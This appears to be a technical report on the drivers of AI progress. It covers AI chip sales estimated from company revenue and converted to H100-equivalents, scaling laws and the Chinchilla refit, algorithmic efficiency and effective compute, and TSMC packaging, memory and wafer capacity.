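# Trends in GPU Capacity, Chip Output and Algorithmic Efficiency as Drivers of AI Progress

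## What the three trend lines measure

A modern AI model is a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters. The model's capability depends on how much computation goes into training, how well the training method uses that computation, and how much useful data the developer has. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) treats compute, data and algorithms as the three fundamental factors in the field's progress, and focuses on compute because it is the easiest to count.

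Debates about the pace of AI rely on three trend lines: the output of AI chips, the GPU capacity in data centres, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work, and GPU capacity here includes Google's TPUs and other purpose-built AI chips. The trend lines measure different stages of one production chain and may rise at different rates.

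### From the factory to the model

AI chips start in a factory that turns silicon wafers into processors. A packaging plant joins the processors to memory, and a buyer installs the finished chips in a data centre. Developers can then use them for experiments, training runs or inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a model.

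Analysts measure chip output at the point of delivery. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates deliveries in its *AI Chip Sales* database from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. The database includes chips that are ready for installation but not yet running, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Researchers measure installed capacity at the next stage, estimating it site by site, as in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Because many developers rent compute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the last step, from the training run to the model.

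A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The comparison is based on chip specifications, and real performance can fall short of those by different amounts for different chips.

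So H100e measures capacity, and FLOP measures work done. What connects them is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × share of the peak achieved

A developer can raise any of the four. Epoch AI estimated that among leading models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, more than the 3.6 these three multiply to, because the data on each come from partly different sets of models. Longer runs alone would have made training compute grow faster than the hardware. A leading developer can also take a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI finds that there is still a lot of AI compute that the top developers do not use.

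Chip figures can also refer to a stock or a flow. The stock is all the capacity that exists at a given date, such as the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026. The flow is the capacity added in a quarter or a year. Suppose buyers receive 1 million H100e in one year, 2.5 million in the next and 6.25 million in the third. The flow grows 2.5 times a year, while the stock goes from 1 million to 3.5 million to 9.75 million, growing 3.5 times and then 2.8 times. If the flow kept growing at the same rate, the stock's growth would approach 2.5 times a year as the early years became a small share of the total. If deliveries instead stayed at 6.25 million a year after the third year, the flow would stop growing at once, but the stock would still rise to 16 million and then to about 22 million.

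When the stock grows steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. Ignoring retirements therefore has little effect on the totals while that growth lasts.

### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity that grows g times a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its version of November 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, which gives a doubling time of 8.32 / 0.916, or 9 months. Growth of 3.3 times a year gives 8.32 / 1.194, or 7 months, the figure that Emberson reported for an earlier fit in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Emberson uses the term "computing capacity", but the line was fitted to quarterly sales, not to the total stock of computing power.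 The two-month difference in doubling time has a large effect over four years, in which growth of 2.5 times a year compounds to 39 times and growth of 3.3 times a year to 119 times.

Charts of these quantities nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at x and grows by a factor of g each year, after t years it is x × gᵗ, and its logarithm is log x + t × log g. Plotted against t, this is a straight line with slope log g. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so a quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year has a slope of about 0.40.

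On a logarithmic chart, a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend. A straight line fitted through a bent series gives an average growth rate that may not match any actual year. According to Epoch AI, the quarterly flow of chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the average depends a good deal on the starting date.

### Moore's law and "AI and Compute"

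The habit of reading progress off such charts comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The industry came to put the doubling time at two years. OpenAI's 2020 post *AI and efficiency* compares 64 transistors in 1965 with 8.5 billion in the iPhone 11, which came out in 2019. That is 27 doublings in 54 years, or one every two years.

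OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applied the method to AI. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law would have given a sevenfold increase. The chart supporting this claim, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 Go-playing program.

OpenAI had two ways to estimate each point, and the image classifier AlexNet illustrates both. AlexNet was trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming the chips achieved a third of their peak, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network and multiplying by the number of images and passes gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Such close agreement was partly luck. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a chart that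 spans a factor of 300,000.

The rise came partly from faster chips, but mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers being willing to pay for them. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, which left a lot of room for spending to grow. It expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

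The trend did not last. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. For a separate group of very large models, which began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, the doubling time was about 10 months. The researchers attribute the earlier figure of 3.4 months to a small sample and to the assumption of a single trend, because a line that starts among ordinary models and ends among very large ones is too steep.

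In May 2024 Epoch AI updated its analysis with three times as much data and found that growth in frontier training compute had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. This figure excludes two versions of AlphaGo, whose training compute went mostly into simulating games. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

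The old line overshot by a factor of about 50,000. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months from there would have led to more than 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, the training compute of frontier language models has grown far faster than Moore's law.

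| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 1.41× | 24 months | 0.15 |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chips sold per quarter, earlier fit from 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 0.52 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Largest training runs, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | 3.4 months | 1.06 |

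### How compute and data lower a model's loss

This growth matters mainly because more compute makes models better in a predictable way. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is its average error at that task. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) showed that loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, data and compute, with trends that held over more than six orders of magnitude.

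The same paper explains how to estimate training compute. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, requires about twice as much. The total is therefore about 6N FLOP per token, or C ≈ 6ND for D tokens of training data.

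Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then put size and data into a single formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next.
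- A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β the penalty for a limited amount of training data.
- A, B, α and β are constants which, like E, researchers estimate by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

For a fixed compute budget C, 6ND must stay the same, so a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens, and loss is lowest at some intermediate size. To find that size, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They concluded that N and D should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any additional compute to make models larger, and developers had followed that advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the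 disagreement partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule for dividing compute between model size and data by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

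However, the constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points read off one of that paper's charts and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the 2022 paper's other two methods, whereas the published formula implied about 70. The refitted values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366.

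With these numbers, the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00 for Gopher and 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.97 for Chinchilla. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. The gap of 0.03 accompanies a difference of nearly eight points on MMLU. It is small relative to the total loss, but E accounts for most of that total in both models, and only the loss above E can be reduced. A hundred times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly into ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, would lower the predicted loss only to 1.89. Steady reductions in loss therefore require exponential growth in compute, and the amount of data needed grows as the square root of compute.

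Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule for allocating training compute, but developers also have other costs to consider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models far beyond that ratio because small models are cheaper to run. The best ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

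### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The third trend line tracks gains in algorithmic efficiency, such as Chinchilla beating Gopher without more or faster chips. In 2020, OpenAI defined algorithmic efficiency as the reduction in compute needed to train a specific capability. It compared the effect to inflation in reverse, because a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Compute totals from different years therefore need adjusting before they can be compared.

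Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. For example, a model might need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score in a base year, while two years later a developer can reach the same score with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourfold gain. If the developer then uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a new model, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40 times the first model's, although its training compute is only ten times as large.

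Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the slopes of the two add on a logarithmic chart. If training compute grows 4 times a year (doubling every 6 months) and efficiency doubles every 12 months, effective compute grows 8 times a year and doubles every 4 months. Measured rates are much less certain for efficiency than for hardware. Some efficiency estimates also include gains from better data, as in Epoch AI's measure of "software progress".

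A single number can describe the gain only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In the scaling law, this holds if the method lowers A or B, which shifts the whole curve of loss against compute. It fails if the method changes α or β, which tilts the curve. It also fails for Chinchilla's recipe, whose gain depends on the loss being matched. On the refitted constants, a model with the best balance of size and data would have matched Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute, a gain of two. Matching Chinchilla's slightly lower loss while staying at 300 billion tokens would have taken a model of about 2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

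## AI chip output, estimated from company accounts

Most companies that sell AI chips publish their revenue but not how many chips they sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much buyers spent on each type of chip in a quarter and divides that by the chip's price. Its database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, all other designers combined, including Meta and Microsoft with their in-house chips, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

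### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia sells more AI computing power than all the others combined, and its accounts are the most detailed. Epoch AI's calculation for Nvidia has five steps:

1. Take the compute revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, which excludes most networking equipment, and remove 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, they reported $11 billion in sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H100.
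3. Divide each model's revenue by a range of plausible prices from press and analysts' reports, such as $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 in 2025.
4. Reassign the chips to calendar quarters, because Nvidia's own quarters end about a month later.
5. Convert the chips into H100e.

Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. It uses the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its interval. For most of these intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

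Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. TPUs had no public price, so Epoch AI estimates one from the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, plus Broadcom's profit margin of around 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

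The evidence for the other designers is more mixed. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, which provides a basis for estimating its output from revenue, as with Nvidia. Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in early 2026. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figure is not a fully independent check on the method because, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a bug fix pushed the estimate above Nvidia's figure and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions to compensate. It left the Blackwell gap of about 15% unresolved, so that gap is a better guide to the size of the error.

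Errors for other designers can be larger. Epoch AI first estimated from Amazon's data centres that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure. In January 2026 it also revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google moved from one TPU generation to the next. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their total computing power by 36%. Placing a faster chip in the wrong quarter distorts the estimated growth rate as well as the totals, whereas using prices that were 10% too high in every quarter would distort only the totals.

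### One quarter's sales

The table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 shows how the pieces add up for July to September 2025. Its largest entry is the B300, the later of Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips. About $23.3 billion of sales at about $43,000 each makes 541,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they provide 1.37 million H100e, with an interval of 1.16 million to 1.61 million. Repeating this for every chip gives the quarter's total:

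| Designer | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |
| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 | 1.02 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 | 0.67 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | 1.77 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | 0.66 |
| Total | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 | 1.44 |

Nvidia sold 38% of the chips and 61% of the computing power. The Amazon row predates the Trainium2 correction, which roughly halves Amazon's figure and lowers the quarter's total by about 5%. New chips are the hardest to count. The estimate for Google's TPUv7, which had just entered production, has an interval of 24,000 to 78,000 chips.

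### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that sales were growing 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), based on quarterly data since the start of 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gave a lower estimate of 2.5 times in October 2026. It also used quarterly sales, but only from 2024 on, so it excludes the sixfold growth of 2023. Demand for computing power surged that year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the H100 had just come onto the market. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

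The choice of starting date explains most of the difference. Fitting the same kind of line to the January table, using only the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, gives growth of 2.7 times a year. Newer sales figures and corrections to older ones can account for the rest.

| Quarterly sales included | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026: since 2022 | 3.3× |
| January table, complete quarters from the second of 2022 to the third of 2025 | 3.9× |
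| The same quarters, Nvidia and Google only | 3.6× |
| January table, first quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7× |
| Epoch AI, October 2026: since 2024 | 2.5× |

The refits also reveal two weaknesses in the January figure. First, the published fit may have included a final quarter in which many sales were still missing, which would lower the estimate. A line through only the complete quarters gives growth of 3.9 times a year, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimate, and adding the two incomplete quarters at either end of the table reduces this to 3.4. Second, AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table only in 2024, although they were selling chips earlier, and this pushes the estimate up. They account for a quarter of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's table, although Epoch AI considered the effect minimal on the grounds that they made up less than 10% of output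 at that point. Leaving them out lowers growth from 3.9 to 3.6 times a year.

Growth of 2.5 times a year may be closer to normal than the boom of 2023. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3 times a year from 2019, although that figure measures the accumulated stock of chips and covers only Nvidia.

The evidence of further slowing since 2024 is weak. Epoch AI sees some signs of it, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its quarter in July 2026. Sales growth also varies from quarter to quarter even when the trend is steady. Growth of 2.5 times a year means about 26% a quarter, but the January table shows increases of 43%, 12% and 28% in the first three quarters of 2025,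 so one slow quarter is poor evidence of a lasting slowdown.

The computing power of Google's TPUs, by contrast, doubled in a single quarter of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this helped sustain the overall growth rate. Broadcom's forecast suggests that the rise will continue. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026), and it expected $21.7 billion in the next, an increase of 30%. That revenue includes networking chips and sales to other customers, so it is only a rough guide to TPU output.

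### How sales build the stock

From 2022 through 2025, the companies that Epoch AI tracks sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that this cumulative total tripled during 2025, and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024.

Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If quarterly sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, each quarter's sales will be 1.26 times the previous quarter's. Sales in the four quarters of 2026 would then be about 5.0, 6.3, 8.0 and 10.0 million H100e. This would add 29 million in total and bring the stock to about 49 million, before subtracting retired chips.

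The result depends a little on the starting point and somewhat more on the growth rate. Epoch AI's figures for spending by chip imply sales nearer 4.4 million in the last quarter of 2025, which would raise the result to about 52 million. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year the stock would reach 56 million, and with no growth in quarterly sales it would still reach 36 million.

Epoch AI expects AI chips to last three to six years. The chips sold in 2022 and 2023 amount to about 1.6 million H100e, or 3% of 49 million, so retiring them would barely change these totals.

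### More chips and better chips

Sales measured in H100e can grow because companies sell more chips or because each chip is faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports about 800,000 TPUs from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, which means the average chip was about 21% faster and most of the growth came from volume. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun shipping a new model, the TPU 8i, during its third fiscal quarter.

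In the January table, Google bought 781,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with a combined computing power of 0.8 million H100e. A year later, the number of chips was almost the same, but their combined computing power was 2.5 times as high. TPU sales had dropped to around 485,000 in the second quarter of 2026, so much of the 65% rise in chip numbers the following quarter was a recovery.

Nvidia's growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 also came from better chips. It sold slightly fewer AI chips than a year earlier (1.03 million against 1.07 million) but 2.9 times as much computing power. A Blackwell chip contains two processor dies, while an H100 has one. The number of dies Nvidia sold grew by a factor of about 1.8, and the speed of each die by a factor of about 1.6. Part of the improvement per chip therefore came from extra silicon in each package, which uses factory capacity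 just as extra chips would.

Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the total peak speed of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Since 2023 it has risen by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, doubling every 1.7 years. Chips have become more expensive, but their speed has risen faster. Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold in complete systems, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast.

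Price-performance improves in bursts. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures shows that growth in output relied mainly on money in 2024 and more on better value in 2025:

| Year | Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
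| 2023 | $39 billion | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× |

If chips improved at the average rate, spending would have to grow about 1.7 times a year for computing power to grow 2.5 times a year. In a year without a new generation of chips, spending would have to grow much faster.

Average price-performance also depends on who makes the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPUv6e delivers nearly six times as much peak speed per dollar as an H100. Part of that advantage reflects pricing, since Google pays Broadcom a smaller margin than Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia. A shift in spending from Nvidia to custom chips would therefore raise measured price-performance even if no chip got faster.

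### What H100-equivalents leave out

Chips with the same peak speed can differ greatly in memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e. The B200 and B300 both count as 2.53 H100e, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

These differences matter most in inference. A model first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read this data, often limits how fast the model writes. Large models also run across many chips, which must exchange results as they work.

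Chip specifications can be a misleading guide to value. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by the chip industry analysts SemiAnalysis, compared Nvidia systems built with B300s and B200s, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The newer B300 system costs 20% more per hour. Based on its specifications, it should deliver at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but the best measured gain was 2.31 times. The B300s' larger memory let one rack run arrangements of the model that would not fit on a rack of B200s. In H100e per dollar, the newer system would appear to be worse value. The 2.31 times gain was a peak result on one very large model, so the average gain across all uses is probably smaller.

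The total memory bandwidth and total arithmetic speed of AI chips shipped since 2022 have grown at about the same pace. Epoch AI reports that these chips have a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1 times a year. The running total of H100e from the same starting date rose from about 0.28 million at the end of 2022 to about 20 million at the end of 2025, which is also roughly 4.1 times a year. Both totals have grown faster than quarterly sales, which grew 2.5 times a year, because they start in 2022, when the count was small.

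A new measure, the Inference Performance Index, provides stronger evidence that H100e does not fully capture what chips can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips for inference on their memory and their communication with other chips as well as their arithmetic speed, so a chip that calculates quickly but waits for data scores lower than its peak speed would suggest. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data to estimate the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

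Epoch AI considers its H100e conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. They fit pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at each task before the developer adjusts it. Much of that work is inference, which also depends on memory. As developers put more of their training compute into reinforcement learning, H100e will understate the growth in useful training capacity if chips keep improving faster at inference than at arithmetic.

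## Factory capacity for wafers, packaging and memory

The number of AI chips that buyers can receive next year depends largely on factories and machines that already exist or are on order. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through the factories of TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes processors designed by other companies.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip has three main ingredients:

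- **Logic.** TSMC prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and cuts the wafer into dies. Each generation of the process has a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. AI dies are large, so a wafer holds only dozens of them, and between 15% and 50% typically fail testing.
- **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies on top of each other. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, 3.6 times as much as an H100.
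- **Packaging.** In TSMC's CoWoS process (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them. When packaging fails, the processor and memory inside are lost too.

A finished chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits output. Suppose one month's supply includes enough logic dies for 1.5 million chips, HBM for 1.1 million and packaging for 1 million. Manufacturers can finish 1 million chips, and more logic wafers would not increase output. Expanding packaging by 20% would raise output by only 10%, because memory would run out at 1.1 million chips.

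### What AI chips used in 2025

In 2025, packaging and memory were the scarce components. Epoch AI found that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 nm to 5 nm processes).

To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, $8 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the market, so the world total was about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch AI used Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end figures.

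Epoch AI based its demand figures on its own estimates of chip sales. It used the size of each chip's dies, its memory, the number of packages that fit on a wafer and the failure rates to calculate how much of each component those sales required. It then added the parts and unsold chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories.

TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The logic wafers for chips sold in 2025 therefore date from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Comparing 2025 sales with all the wafers made in calendar 2025 would include wafers made too late to be in those chips. Because supply was growing fast, this would make AI's share look too small.

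A more detailed Epoch AI account gives slightly different shares for 2025: 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. It counts logic wafers when TSMC finishes them, about 10 weeks before the chips ship. Some of its inputs are close to outside estimates. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is larger for Google's chips in 2025, where Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000.

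AI companies had plenty of logic capacity to bid for, but very little in packaging or memory. The low share of advanced logic does not mean that spare wafers were available, because makers of phones and computers were using most of the other 90%. Nor does a high share prove a shortage, since the remainder could be idle capacity, other designers' chips or error.

The quarterly figures show pressure on supply shifting from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% to 86% in the rest of 2025, as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM was 64% to 68% throughout 2024 and reached 97% by the end of 2025. The B300 needs far more memory than earlier chips, and US export controls had cut China's purchases. The 97% figure is less certain than the annual one because it depends on when Nvidia bought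 the memory in its inventory.

### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2027

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers, so all figures for it come from analysts, investors or suppliers. Epoch AI collected year-end estimates for 2023 to 2025 and a forecast for 2026 from the trade press. In June 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported a higher estimate from institutional investors. A month later, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported figures that equipment makers attributed to TSMC.

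| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts |
| End of 2026, older forecast | 90,000–110,000 | Analysts and trade press |
| 2026, as of June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Investors |
| End of 2026, as of July 2026 | over 130,000 | Equipment makers |
| End of 2027, target | about 200,000 | Equipment makers |
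| End of 2027, optimistic view | 240,000–260,000 | Market expectations |

Based on the midpoints, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and is on course to grow by about 1.9 again in 2026. Growth would slow to a factor of 1.5 under the 2027 target, though the equipment makers regard that target as a minimum.

The only figure attributed to TSMC itself is a growth rate. According to TrendForce, the company forecast in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At that rate, capacity would grow at least 19-fold over the five years. If it reaches 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, it must have been below about 10,600 in 2022, which is consistent with the estimates for 2023.

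The older forecasts for 2026 now look too low. According to equipment makers, TSMC had planned for 110,000 wafers a month, so 130,000 would exceed the plan by 18%. This one case is weak evidence that the 2027 target will also prove too low. TSMC has reason to plan cautiously. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he believed each customer was honest about its needs, but that the sum of their forecasts was still not the truth. On the same call, TSMC raised the year's investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

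TSMC's figures also leave out other packaging companies. The investors TrendForce cites expected those companies to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total close to 200,000 a month in 2026. Better yields can add almost nothing more, because the success rate was already above 98% in May, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

### Why computing power grows faster than wafers

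AI computing power has grown much faster than the supply of silicon. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid- to high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the company's October 2026 earnings call. Advanced logic capacity has grown faster, and AI chips have taken a rising share of it. The table combines Epoch AI's component estimates with its figure for the growth in chip sales.

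| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers, all buyers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5× |
| Advanced logic wafers, four AI designers | 177,000 | 383,000 | 2.2× |
| CoWoS wafers, Nvidia, Google and AMD | 287,000 | 513,000 | 1.8× |
| HBM, four AI designers | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× |
| AI computing power sold | | | 2.7× |

Computing power per CoWoS wafer rose by a factor of about 1.5. Roughly half of the gain came from fitting more processor silicon onto each packaging wafer, and the rest from more computing power per logic wafer. The real improvement was probably larger, because Nvidia ended 2025 with about 700,000 unsold H200s, which had used wafers but do not appear in sales.

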